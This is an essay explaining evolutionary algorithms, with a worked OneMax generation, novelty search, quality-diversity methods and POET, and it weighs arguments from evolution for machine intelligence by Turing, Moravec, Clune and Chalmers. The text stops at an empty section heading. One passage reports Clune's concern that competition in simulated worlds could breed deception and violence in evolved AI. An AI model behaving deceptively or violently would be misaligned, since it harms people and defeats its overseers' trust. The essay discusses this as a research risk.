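# Evolutionary Algorithms as a Route to Machine Intelligence, and the Limits of Arguments from Evolution

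## How an evolutionary algorithm searches

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and builds the next population from altered copies of those that scored well. Engineers and computer scientists have worked on such methods since the 1950s. They use them when there are too many possible answers to check one by one and nobody knows how to calculate the best one directly, as when designing a wing, laying out a circuit or scheduling work in a workshop. Evolutionary algorithms also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, because natural selection produced the human brain.

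Most problems of interest have far too many possible solutions to check them all. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, invented the genetic algorithm, the best-known type of evolutionary algorithm. In *Genetic Algorithms*, a 1992 article for *Scientific American*, he estimated that there are about 10^60 strategies for playing chess, most of them bad, assuming ten alternatives at each move and thirty moves a side.

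### The loop

A programmer must first decide how to encode each candidate solution as a genome. Darrell Whitley, in a 1994 tutorial, says the encoding is usually a simple data structure that resembles a chromosome. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Melanie Mitchell (1995) gives the example of a robot that must get from the entrance of a room to the exit in at most 100 moves. Each move takes two bits: 00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward and 11 for right. A complete route is a string of 200 bits, and there are about 1.6 × 10^60 such strings.

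The programmer also has to write a fitness function, the rule that gives each candidate its score. For the robot, the computer follows the moves in the string and counts how many steps the robot would still need to reach the exit. A candidate with fewer remaining steps gets a higher fitness.

After that the procedure runs by itself. Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, her 1996 textbook, sets out the simplest version roughly as follows:

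1. Create a population of random genomes, typically between 50 and 1,000 of them.
2. Score every genome with the fitness function.
3. Select two parents by a weighted lottery, in which a higher score brings better odds. The same genome can win more than once.
4. Cross the parents over, with a probability of about 0.7: cut both strings at the same random point and exchange the pieces, which gives two offspring. If no crossover happens, the offspring are plain copies.
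5. Mutate the offspring by flipping each bit with a small probability, about one in a thousand.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the offspring make up a full population, and replace the old population with the new one.
7. Return to step 2, and stop when some candidate is good enough, when the computing budget runs out or when the scores no longer rise.

One pass through the loop is a generation, and a run commonly takes from 50 to 500 generations or more. Nearly every step involves chance, so two runs on the same problem can go quite differently, and researchers tend to report averages over many runs. Details also vary between versions of the algorithm. In the version Holland describes, the offspring replace only the low scorers, and the parents stay in the population alongside their children.

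### One generation by hand

Take genomes of six bits and let the fitness of each be the number of ones it contains. Nobody needs a computer to see that the best string is 111111, which makes this a convenient toy. Programmers call it OneMax, and *The Canonical Genetic Algorithm*, a tutorial for a software library, lists it among the most widely used benchmarks for algorithms of this kind. Suppose the random starting population is this:

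| Label | Genome | Fitness | Chance of winning each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110100 | 3 | 3/10 = 30% |
| B | 001111 | 4 | 4/10 = 40% |
| C | 010000 | 1 | 1/10 = 10% |
| D | 100010 | 2 | 2/10 = 20% |

The scores add up to 10, an average of 2.5. Each genome's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by that total. Programmers picture this as a roulette wheel on which B has the widest slice and C the narrowest. Suppose four spins pick A and B as the first pair of parents, and B and D as the second. C drops out, as a genome with a 10% chance per spin will about 66% of the time over four spins.

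A and B cross over after the third bit. A splits into 110 and 100, and B splits into 001 and 111. Swapping the second halves gives 110111 and 001100. The second pair does not cross over, so its offspring start as copies, 001111 and 100010. Then a mutation flips the fourth bit of the copy of D, turning 100010 into 100110.

| Origin | Genome | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A crossed with B | 110111 | 5 |
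| A crossed with B | 001100 | 2 |
| Copy of B | 001111 | 4 |
| Copy of D, mutated | 100110 | 3 |

The total is now 14 and the average 3.5. Selection accounted for three of the four extra ones, since the four chosen parents (with B counted twice) had 13 ones between them, against 10 in the starting population. Crossover only moves ones from one string to another, so it left the total unchanged, but it put five of them in a single genome, more than either parent had. Mutation added the fourth extra one. The example overstates how much mutation usually contributes, because at a rate of one in a thousand, a population of 24 bits would have a flip only about once in 42 generations.

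In the next generation, crossing 110111 with 001111 after the second bit would produce 111111 and complete the search. This works only because some string in the population still has a one in the third place. If every string had a zero there, crossover could not restore the one, and the search would have to wait for a mutation. Holland therefore treats mutation as insurance against the population becoming too uniform to evolve further.

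The procedure can also lose its best genome. In a similar example from Mitchell with four eight-bit strings, the average number of ones rises from 3 to 3.5, but the best string, which has six ones, disappears. Many programmers guard against this by copying the best genome unchanged into the next generation.

### Landscapes and local optima

The standard picture of what the loop does comes from biology. The American geneticist Sewall Wright published a mathematical theory of evolution in 1931 and presented a non-technical account of it at the International Congress of Genetics in 1932, according to the biologist Sergey Gavrilets in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*. Wright pictured every possible genome as a point on a landscape, where similar genomes are neighbours and the height of each point is that genome's fitness, so good solutions are hills and bad ones are valleys. A population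 is a cluster of points, and selection tends to move the cluster uphill.

OneMax is easy to search because changing any zero to a one raises the score, so the landscape has a single peak, 111111, and every uphill path ends there. A small change to the scoring can add a second peak. Suppose 000000 scores 3 and every other score stays the same. Its six neighbours, the strings with a single one, each score 1. This makes 000000 a local optimum, meaning that it scores higher than all its neighbours but is not the best string overall, since 111111 still scores 6.

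If a population has filled up with copies of 000000, crossing any two of them gives the same string again. A mutant with a single 1 is only a third as likely as its parent to be picked in each draw, and its descendants must get through a stretch of low scores before they reach four 1s and outscore 000000. A copy can skip that stretch if at least four bits flip at once, but at the usual mutation rate this happens to only about 15 copies in a trillion.

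Any search by small improvements can get stuck on a peak that is not the highest. Hill climbing, the simplest such method, starts at one point and accepts any change that helps, so it stops at the first peak it reaches. An evolutionary algorithm has an advantage because its population samples many regions at once, which Holland compared to casting a net over the landscape. But the population becomes less spread out as the winners' descendants take over, and once it has gathered on one hill, it has little advantage over hill climbing.

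Wright worried about the same trap in nature. He thought a species could escape it by dividing into small groups, in which chance alone might move one group down from its peak and within reach of a higher one. Biologists still dispute whether this happens often. Living things also may not face a fixed landscape at all, since, as Mitchell points out, an organism's fitness depends on the other organisms around it, so the landscape changes as the population does. In a program like OneMax, the programmer sets the landscape and it doesn't change.

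### What the programmer settles in advance

The programmer shapes the search through the encoding as well as the fitness function, because the encoding decides which candidates can exist. If a robot's genome holds 100 moves, the search can never find a route that takes 120. The political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. As Mitchell describes them, his genomes listed a response to each of the 64 possible histories of the last three turns, plus six letters to stand in for the missing history at the start of play. This encoding allows 2^70 strategies, more than a billion trillion, but none can take account of what happened four turns ago.

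Encoding also determines which candidates are neighbours. If a genome stores a number in ordinary seven-bit binary, 63 is 0111111 and 64 is 1000000. The numbers are consecutive, but a mutation has to flip all seven bits to turn one into the other. Programmers can switch to a different binary code in which consecutive numbers always differ by one bit. This changes the landscape without changing the problem or the fitness function, and the search may get past a point where it was stuck before.

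A worse case is an encoding in which most changes produce no valid candidate. Holland observed that mutating or mating the text of programs in FORTRAN, an early programming language, usually produces something that is no longer a program. Almost every change to a working program therefore leaves the algorithm with no fitness to measure.

The fitness function has to measure progress as well as success. If the robot scored 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for anything else, nearly the whole landscape would be flat, and selection would have no differences to act on until a random string happened to solve the problem. Counting the remaining steps rewards partial progress. Somebody has to devise this measure, and a poor one creates false peaks.

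Then there are the operators, the rules for crossover and mutation, which determine the steps a population can take. If a genome lists the order in which a salesman visits a set of cities, cutting two lists and exchanging the pieces will usually give a route that visits one city twice and misses another, so the programmer needs a form of crossover that only rearranges. In the early 1960s Hans Bremermann, at Berkeley, mated genomes by adding up the corresponding genes of the two parents, which, as Holland notes, could work only for characteristics that make sense when added. Even the plain cut-and-exchange has a bias. Suppose two bits are valuable only in combination. If they sit side by side in a six-bit string, only one of the five possible cuts falls between them; if they sit at opposite ends, every cut does. Crossover therefore preserves some combinations far better than others, and which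 ones depends on the order in which the programmer wrote the genes down. (Holland's schema theorem, his account of why the search is fast, rests on these compact groups.)

The programmer sets the search space, the measure of goodness and the possible steps before the first generation. The results of the search are still unpredictable, because a programmer can define a space of 10^60 routes without knowing which are good.

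### Four families

The main kinds of evolutionary algorithm differ chiefly in what they encode.

Holland developed **genetic algorithms** by the mid-1960s and set out their theory in a 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. The genome is classically a string of bits. According to Mitchell, Holland aimed more to study natural adaptation and bring its mechanisms into computers than to solve any particular problem. He gave crossover the central role, and thought earlier attempts had fared poorly because they relied on mutation.

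**Evolution strategies** arose separately in Germany, where Ingo Rechenberg introduced them in the 1960s and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them further in the 1970s. Their genome is a list of real numbers, such as the measurements that define an airfoil's shape. Rechenberg's first version had a population of two, one parent and one mutated offspring, and did not use crossover. Modern evolution strategies generate many randomly perturbed copies of the list, then move the list towards the copies that scored best.

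**Genetic programming** evolves computer programs. Richard Forsyth evolved small programs in 1981, as did Nichael Cramer in 1985, but John Koza, a former doctoral student of Holland's, established the field with a patent in 1988, a conference paper in 1989 and the first of several books in 1992. The genome is usually a tree. In the tree for the formula (x + 3) × y, the multiplication is at the top, with x + 3 on one branch and y on the other. Crossover swaps whole branches between two trees. A complete branch fits wherever another complete branch was, so the offspring is still a program. This avoids the problem with FORTRAN text and also lets genomes grow or shrink from one generation to the next.

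**Neuroevolution** applies evolutionary algorithms to artificial neural networks, which are made of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. It has no single inventor. Mitchell's 1995 list of things researchers had evolved with genetic algorithms included network weights. In a direct encoding, the genome specifies every weight and sometimes also which units connect to which. An indirect encoding contains rules for growing the network, much as DNA guides the brain's growth without specifying each connection.

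The families of evolutionary algorithms have never been strictly separate. Programmers use operators from one family in another, and Mitchell remarks that researchers often call something a "genetic algorithm" when it is very far from what Holland had in mind.

### Three claims about intelligence

Many AI researchers in the 1990s had come to think that the rules behind intelligence were too complex to write by hand. Mitchell reports that they hoped intelligence would emerge from simple rules applied on a large scale, and she names evolutionary computation as one way to try this. The idea that machine intelligence can be evolved is the first of three claims that rest on evolutionary algorithms or on the process they copy. The second is that the natural evolution of human intelligence shows that engineers can build intelligence too, with or without an evolutionary algorithm. The third is that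 people could direct their own cognitive evolution much as a programmer directs a population of strings.

Two of these claims, about evolving machines and about people directing their own evolution, involve what one might call evolution by design, meaning selection towards a goal that somebody chose. Breeders of crops, racehorses and ornamental roses have done this for millennia, and a programmer who writes a fitness function does the same. The web notebook *Evolutionary computation* also distinguishes artificial selection from natural selection, and recommends the artificial kind to anyone with a particular problem to solve.

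Natural selection has no goal; it only makes genes more common when they help their carriers leave more descendants. As Holland says, biology has no best individual to serve as a target. Human intelligence evolved without anyone scoring organisms on it. But a programmer who wants to evolve intelligence, or a society that wants more of it in its children, must first decide what to measure.

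## The case for evolving machine intelligence

The proposal to evolve an intelligent machine is older than the genetic algorithm. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, made it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which also proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wanted a quicker way to produce it than writing it by hand, which might take sixty people fifty years at his own pace of about a thousand digits a day, even if they discarded nothing.

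### Turing's child machine

Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain, like a new notebook, had little mechanism and many blank pages, and so would be fairly easy to program. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so the experimenter would build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, then build another and compare. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

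Alan Turing expected evolving machine intelligence to be faster than natural evolution. Survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can judge sooner. The experimenter also does not have to wait for a lucky mutation, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would help.

These directed changes make Turing's procedure somewhat different from an evolutionary algorithm, in which mutation is blind and the computer does the selecting. In Turing's version a person both makes the changes and selects among them, one machine at a time, so the process resembles ordinary trial and error about as much as it resembles evolution. Turing did see a use for random search, because many different forms of behaviour would probably satisfy the teacher, and a random search is less likely than a systematic one to spend a long time in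 a region that contains none of them. But he had tried to teach one such machine and did not count the experiment as a real success, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

His proposal nevertheless has the structure that later advocates adopted, in which a slow outer search looks for a good learner and each learner then acquires most of its knowledge on its own.

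### The limits of design by hand

In the 1990s a group at the University of Sussex gave a more definite reason to evolve machines: people would soon be unable to design them. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, started from the robots Rodney Brooks was building at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks wired in a simple behaviour, debugged it, and then added a more complex one on top. Cliff and colleagues expected this to get harder much faster than the number of layers grew, because each new layer can interfere with all the earlier ones, either inside the robot or through its surroundings. Ten modules form 45 pairs that might interact, and twenty form 190. If larger groups can also interact, the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each module added.

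Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) argued in *Artificial Evolution* that people build very complex machines by dividing them into almost insulated parts with well-defined connections. They suspected that a robot able to cope with the real world could not be divided so neatly, since even an insect's small nervous system has intricate dynamics. They saw no evidence that people could design such a system by traditional analysis.

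An evolutionary algorithm avoids the difficulty because it does not require a theory of why a controller works. The programmer scores what the robot does, and selection determines the wiring. In the Sussex group's early simulations, robots evolved to steer by sight even though the fitness functions did not explicitly require them to use visual input. Cliff and colleagues called natural evolution the existence proof that the method could work, "given appropriate resources".

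They did not expect to evolve a sophisticated robot from random strings in one run. They pointed out that each species adapts from what its ancestors were, and that no animal is the solution to a problem posed four billion years ago. They therefore wanted genomes that could grow longer and a series of gradually harder tasks, so that the algorithm would only ever search for improvements to a robot that already worked. They also preferred to evolve networks of very simple units rather than programs in a high-level language, because the designer of a language builds his prejudices into it.

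Other researchers applied the argument to AI as a whole. In *On evolving intelligence*, De Jong (1996) saw signs that the field was reaching the limits of what it could build by hand, and urged it to consider evolving intelligence seriously. In *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Sussex, Channon (1996) argued that even the fitness function should be removed. Because nobody can specify what intelligence is, nobody can write a rule that scores it, and Channon thought intelligence was more likely to emerge in a virtual world without such a rule.

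The Sussex argument from complexity is a good reason to automate the search instead of writing every rule by hand, but it is a weaker reason to choose evolution in particular. Gradient descent, in which a computer calculates how each weight in a network affects the error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it, also produces networks that nobody could have written by hand.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

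Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, updated the argument for deep learning in *AI-GAs* (2019). He observed that most researchers were by then training networks but still designing the components by hand. A typical paper introduced or refined one component, such as a type of memory or a way of setting the initial weights. Clune called this the manual approach and thought it committed the field to two phases, first finding all the building blocks of intelligence and then fitting them together.

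Clune expected both phases to be hard. His partial list of candidate blocks had dozens of entries, and nobody knew how many were missing or which variant of each was the right one. Combining them might be even harder, because a block that works well with some blocks can fail with others, and debugging the whole would involve hundreds of interacting parts, many of them opaque. The most ambitious attempts he knew of had combined around six to thirteen blocks. He also doubted that scientific culture suited the task, since it rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, and the assembly might need a project like the Apollo programme.

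Clune's alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, a program that starts simple and learns how to produce general AI. General AI here means AI roughly as smart as a human or smarter. The algorithm would automate three jobs that researchers do by hand, which Clune called its three pillars.

The best-studied pillar is the search for architectures, the arrangements of a network's units and connections. By 2019, Clune could cite automatically discovered architectures that had beaten human designs on CIFAR and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had spent years optimising for.

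Another pillar is learning the learning algorithm. Programmers normally choose the rule by which a network learns. In the approach Clune describes, an outer loop instead trains a network on many different tasks and favours whatever helps it learn new tasks faster. In one version, the weights change only between rounds of the outer loop, so within a round the network must learn each new task through changes in its activity alone, much as an animal learns within one lifetime using a brain that evolution shaped over many generations. In Clune's view, the outer loop can be extremely wasteful as long as the learner it produces needs few examples.

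The last pillar is generating the environments in which the learner trains. Clune thought it was the least understood pillar and probably the hardest. A general intelligence would need a vast range of tasks in a sensible order, and he doubted that people could write them all. In self-play, a program improves by competing against copies of itself. Its opponents keep getting harder, but the game stays the same, so a program that only plays Go will not learn to write poetry.

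Clune gave several reasons to expect this approach to overtake the manual one, the main one being the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program the whole system. Then they designed the features it should look for, such as edges, and let it learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let it learn everything, and the results were better. Clune expected learning to replace the remaining hand-designed parts too. He added that an AI-GA could use as much computing power as became available, and that a small team could start on one immediately. He also argued that it was the only approach anyone could be certain would work, because Darwinian evolution, "a remarkably unintelligent algorithm", had already produced the human mind from simple replicators.

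The certainty applies to natural evolution, which had a planet and billions of years. Clune accepted that it used unfathomable amounts of computation. His case depends on researchers identifying what made evolution so productive and reproducing it with far less computation, which he predicted they would do. He thought it more likely than not, with high uncertainty, that an AI-GA would produce general AI before the manual approach did, but he expected the manual approach to produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term. He also thought the AI-GA route was more dangerous, because its products would be harder to understand and competition in a simulated world could breed deception and violence in them, as it has in nature.

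Clune objected when people called his approach evolutionary, because gradient descent or several other methods could run the outer loop just as an evolutionary algorithm could. He also feared that many machine-learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods and would dismiss his idea by association. He borrowed from evolution the arrangement in which a simple process generates both learners and the problems they learn from.

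In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021), the machine-learning researcher Awni Hannun defended the evolutionary part more directly. He pointed out that a child becomes intelligent in a few years with the help of a genome that took nearly four billion years to develop, a ratio of about a billion to one. He thought evolution probably deserved more computing power than researchers were giving it, even if learning within a lifetime is a much more sophisticated process. Hannun conceded that evolutionary algorithms had so far improved the best machine learning only a little, but he thought their fixed, hand-designed parts might be the reason. He wanted to let those parts evolve too, including the encoding and the fitness function.

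### Why aiming at the goal can fail

A program that generates its own environments needs a rule for deciding which ones to keep. Clune rejected the obvious rule of keeping those that make the learner more intelligent, using an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman in which someone tries to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. The fitness landscape would be flat, as it was for the robot that scored only for reaching the exit, until something about as clever as a child existed.

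A score can also lead a search away from the solution, as it did in the altered OneMax problem, where a population of zeros had to score lower before it could score higher. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive and give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer has to push their fingers further in to escape, so any rule that rewarded progress towards freedom would eliminate the people who did this.

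Programmers can cope with deception by protecting variety in the population or, as the Sussex group proposed, by setting a series of graded tasks that lead to the final one. But a series of tasks works only if somebody already knows the intermediate steps, which Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones, and nobody knows them for an ambitious goal. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* states the general rule that the more ambitious the objective, the less information its score gives about which direction to search.

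Stanley came to this view through Picbreeder, a website that he and his students at the University of Central Florida had built. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019) describes how visitors saw fifteen images, clicked on one they liked, and got fifteen mutated versions of it. In 2007 Stanley was breeding from a picture that looked like an alien's face when the eyes happened to move down and began to look like wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a sports car. He doubted that he could have bred one by trying to. When he traced the ancestry of other striking images on the site, he found that nearly all had come from images that looked quite different.

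Clune gives a similar example from technology, noting that nobody would have invented the microwave oven by rewarding engineers for heating food faster, because the crucial step was research on radar. Stanley's example from biology is the flatworm, an ancestor of ours that was not very intelligent but had a body with matching left and right sides, a plan that every later vertebrate brain inherited. Anyone selecting for intelligence at the time would have had no reason to favour it.

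Lehman and Stanley also draw on a dispute among biologists about why some lineages become more complex. One view, which they describe as growing but controversial, attributes this mainly to random change rather than selection. Life began simple, so random change had more room to increase complexity than to reduce it. Strong selection may even have held complexity back by removing everything that departed from a locally successful design. If this view is right, an algorithm that copies selection towards a goal may leave out the part of evolution that mattered most for producing brains.

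Picbreeder is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because people chose which pictures to evolve. They could see that an alien's eyes might become wheels, or at least that the picture was interesting. To show that a computer could succeed without a goal, Stanley and Lehman had to replace human interest with a measure that a program could calculate.

### Novelty search

They used novelty. In novelty search, a candidate's score depends on how different its behaviour is from behaviour the search has already seen, and success at the task counts for nothing. The programmer decides how to describe a behaviour. For a robot in a maze, it could be the place where the robot ends up. The score, which Lehman and Stanley call sparseness and write as ρ, is the average distance from a behaviour to its nearest neighbours. In the notation that *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on their method, also uses:

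ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ is the most similar behaviour on record, μ₂ is the next most similar, and so on. The programmer supplies the distance measure and chooses k, the number of neighbours to count, by experiment. The program also keeps an archive of past behaviours. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, another student paper, explains that a new behaviour enters the archive if its sparseness exceeds a set threshold.

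Suppose k is 3. One robot stops in a well-explored corner, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the three nearest recorded stopping places, and scores 2. Another stops in an empty corridor, at distances of 6, 7 and 8, and scores 7. The second robot is more likely to leave offspring, even if the corridor leads away from the exit. If many of its descendants then stop in the same corridor, the distances there shrink, and later robots that stop there score lower.

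Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated wheeled robots in a maze. For comparison, they also evolved robots in the usual way, scoring each by how close it came to the exit in a straight line. According to Quanta Magazine, the usual method evolved a robot that reached the exit in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search, which did not take the exit into account, did so in 39 of 40.

Robots scored on their straight-line distance to the exit got stuck in dead ends that came near the exit but did not lead to it. Novelty search stops rewarding a dead end once enough robots have visited it. Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search produced two-legged walkers that travelled significantly further than those selected for distance.

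Proponents of novelty search argue that it won't wander forever among useless behaviours, because there are far fewer behaviours than genomes. Countless settings of the weights in a walking robot's controller make it fall over at once, and these all count as much the same behaviour, so the search soon has to move on. Once it has used up the simple behaviours, only more complex ones are new.

The maze suited novelty search, though. Its walls enclosed a limited space, so a search that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. This isn't guaranteed when the possible behaviours are effectively endless and the interesting ones rare, as they would be for general intelligence. The programmer also still makes an important choice in deciding which differences count as novel. Lehman and Stanley themselves said that novelty search was not a panacea.

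Clune thought that novelty alone was unlikely to reproduce what happened on Earth, because natural selection also favors doing things well. For example, faster cheetahs tend to outcompete slower ones. He and others therefore developed quality-diversity algorithms, which divide the possibilities into niches and keep the best candidate found in each. A program that designs robots might keep the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. If a mutated copy of one niche's best candidate does better in another niche than the current best there, the copy replaces it. This way, a design developed for one purpose can help a search that has stalled on another.

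### POET

All these methods work on problems that a person has set. In POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, the problems evolve as well. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, a team at Uber AI Labs that included Clune and Stanley, tried it on simulated two-legged walkers in a flat, two-dimensional world. One list of numbers describes each obstacle course: how rough the ground is, how wide the gaps are, how high the stumps. Another list holds the weights of the neural network that controls a walker. Each course has its own walker, and the program runs roughly as follows:

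1. Start with one easy course and one walker, and improve the walker's weights with an evolution strategy.
2. When a walker does well enough on its course, copy the course and change it slightly, for example by widening a gap.
3. Try the existing walkers on the new course. Discard it if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any.
4. If the course survives, give it a copy of the walker that did best there, and start improving that copy. Training on the older courses continues in parallel.
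5. From time to time, test walkers on one another's courses. When a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

The test in step 3 gives the walkers problems slightly beyond their present ability. An earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, evolved mazes together with robots to solve them, but it threw away any maze that no current robot could solve. POET can keep a course that no walker has yet mastered if it seems that one might learn it with training.

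The transfers in step 5 were essential. Quanta Magazine describes a walker that had learned to cross flat ground while dragging one knee, a gait that small changes did not improve. The program then moved the walker to a course with short stumps, which nobody had planned as training for flat ground, and it had to learn to stand up. When it returned to the flat ground, it finished much faster than before.

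Wang and colleagues then took difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and tried to solve them by other means. Training a new walker directly on such a course failed, and so did a planned curriculum that began with an easy course and gradually made it more like the hard one. They concluded that POET's indirect route, with its side branches and the transfers between them, had mattered.

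This is good evidence that a direct attempt at a hard problem can fail where an indirect one succeeds. It doesn't show that POET could solve a hard problem chosen by someone else, because the comparison used only courses that POET had already reached, and POET did not have to solve any others. Clune sees this freedom as an advantage, because nobody has to define general intelligence in advance and people would recognise it when it appeared. But it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a particular ability by a particular date.

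POET's world was also very small, because its courses could vary only in roughness, gaps and obstacles. They could never include a door, a game of chess or another walker to talk to, so POET was bound to run out of new kinds of course. The follow-up *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledged that the original still struggled to balance creativity against optimisation, a long-standing difficulty in the field. Clune had proposed to remove the limit on courses by having neural networks generate the environments, since a network could in principle describe any world. He admitted that so large a space might be impossible to search, and he had no settled answer as to which new worlds a program should prefer.

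### Evolution on top of trained models

In 2019 Clune imagined a process that could start with very little and improve from there, though he allowed it some help. It might begin with neural networks and ready-made niches, and its environment generator might draw on the internet for pictures to classify, videos to imitate and textbook problems to solve.

Large language models have since made much more help available to evolutionary search. Engineers train these networks by gradient descent on huge quantities of human writing, and the models can write and revise computer programs. By 2025 advocates of open-ended search, including Clune, were building on them. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and in coding agents that rewrite their own code, a language model proposes changes and an evolutionary loop keeps the useful ones. People still design the model and its training, so evolution supplements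 human design in these systems.

Language models also count against one part of Clune's case. They acquired a wide range of abilities from a fairly small set of hand-designed components and a great deal of data, without anyone first assembling hundreds of building blocks. Clune had allowed for this possibility, writing that if a few simple principles were enough and the system learned the rest, the result would look more like an AI-GA than like the manual approach. On that reading he was right about learning, but the models learned from human text and did not need an evolving world.

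Building on a trained model brings the method closer to what Turing described in 1950. He wanted changes to come from an experimenter who could see why a machine was failing, and a language model can sometimes fill that role. But starting from a trained model also makes the results poor evidence for the older, bolder claim that evolution could produce intelligence from a simple beginning, because the model has already learned from a large part of what people have written.

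## The case that evolution shows intelligence can be engineered

Natural selection produced brains without foresight or any understanding of them. People can plan, calculate and learn from their mistakes, so perhaps they can produce intelligence too, even if they need a method other than evolving it inside a computer.

### Moravec and the comparison with flight

Hans Moravec, who was working on computer vision at Stanford University, made an early version of this argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He began by surveying clever animals that had evolved on widely separated branches of the animal kingdom. He thought these examples should give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order".

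Moravec's reason was that evolution and technology work in much the same way. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from different lines. For both, the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. Thirty parts with two options each can be combined in about a billion ways. A designer who chooses the options for ten parts at a time needs only about 3,000 trials, though the result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design. Evolution built in stages like this, from proteins to cells to organs to animals. Human culture also builds in stages, but people can exchange ideas and predict how simple things will turn out, which Moravec thought made culture orders of magnitude faster.

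Moravec compared the situation to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it, and people far surpassed these animals within a few decades of their own first successes. He also likened computing power to engine power. Flight is very difficult with a weak engine, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. He estimated that the computers of his day were about a million times weaker than the human nervous system, and thought the electronics industry could close the gap in ten years.

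Moravec stated the general premise behind this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a revised essay he began in 1976 and finished in 1978. If something has evolved, he wrote, then designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task". This premise is weaker than it may appear, because a task can be possible and still take centuries. Cells had existed for more than three billion years, yet engineers at the time could not build even a bacterium. Moravec based his timetable on trends in computer hardware, not on evolution.

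The history of flight supports him only in part. According to Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird*, early experimenters who followed the model of birds got unimpressive results, so birds showed that flight was possible but not how to achieve it. Aeroplanes were faster than any bird within a few decades, but engineers seem to have needed about a century to surpass animals in energy efficiency, measured by how far they could carry a given mass on a given amount of energy. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines on this measure and found that the best animal was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine. AI Impacts later reversed this conclusion in an updated comparison that included the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone about a hundred times as efficient as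 the wandering albatross.

Moravec's essay also drew an unsigned reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), which survives among the AI pioneer John McCarthy's computer files. Its writer shared Moravec's general optimism but doubted that existing ideas would necessarily produce human-level intelligence, even on machines a billion times as powerful. The writer also thought existing computers might be enough if they were programmed well. The evolution of brains cannot settle this disagreement, because it doesn't show whether engineers lack computing power or ideas.

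### Chalmers's two premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more compact version in *The Singularity* (2010), as part of a larger argument that machines will eventually become far more intelligent than people. His two premises were that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that, if it did, people can produce AI before long. By AI he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, judged by its behaviour, and by "before long" he meant within centuries. He concluded that AI will come unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it.

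The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Few people would deny that evolution produced human intelligence. Chalmers supported the step from what evolution did to what engineers can do by observing that evolution works without any prior intelligence or forethought, and that people, who have both, should in principle be able to get the same result much faster.

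Chalmers also listed ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have had supernatural help, relied on a process that isn't mechanical, needed a history too complex to duplicate, or required an enormous amount of luck. He responded by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes it easier to accept that engineers could match evolution, because they would only have to match a process that involved no miracles and no extraordinary luck. But it makes the claim about history harder to establish, because we can't observe how much luck the evolution of human intelligence took.

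Evolution has produced intelligence only in living tissue, which leaves open whether computers can have it too. Chalmers had a separate argument for this step, that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to critics, he made brain simulation his main argument and gave the evolutionary one "a secondary role". One of those critics, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, had suggested that artificial evolution might need more complexity than anyone could supply in time. Chalmers replied that it would only have to be similar enough to natural history to produce an intelligent system, without repeating all of it. He said he would be surprised if the necessary complexity were out of reach for centuries, but he had no decisive argument that it wasn't, and he also worried that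 luck might be involved.

The evolutionary argument is more effective against the AI researcher Igor Aleksander's claim that nobody could design a system more intelligent than humans without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that artificial evolution or machine learning might produce intelligence without such knowledge.

### Shulman and Bostrom's two arguments

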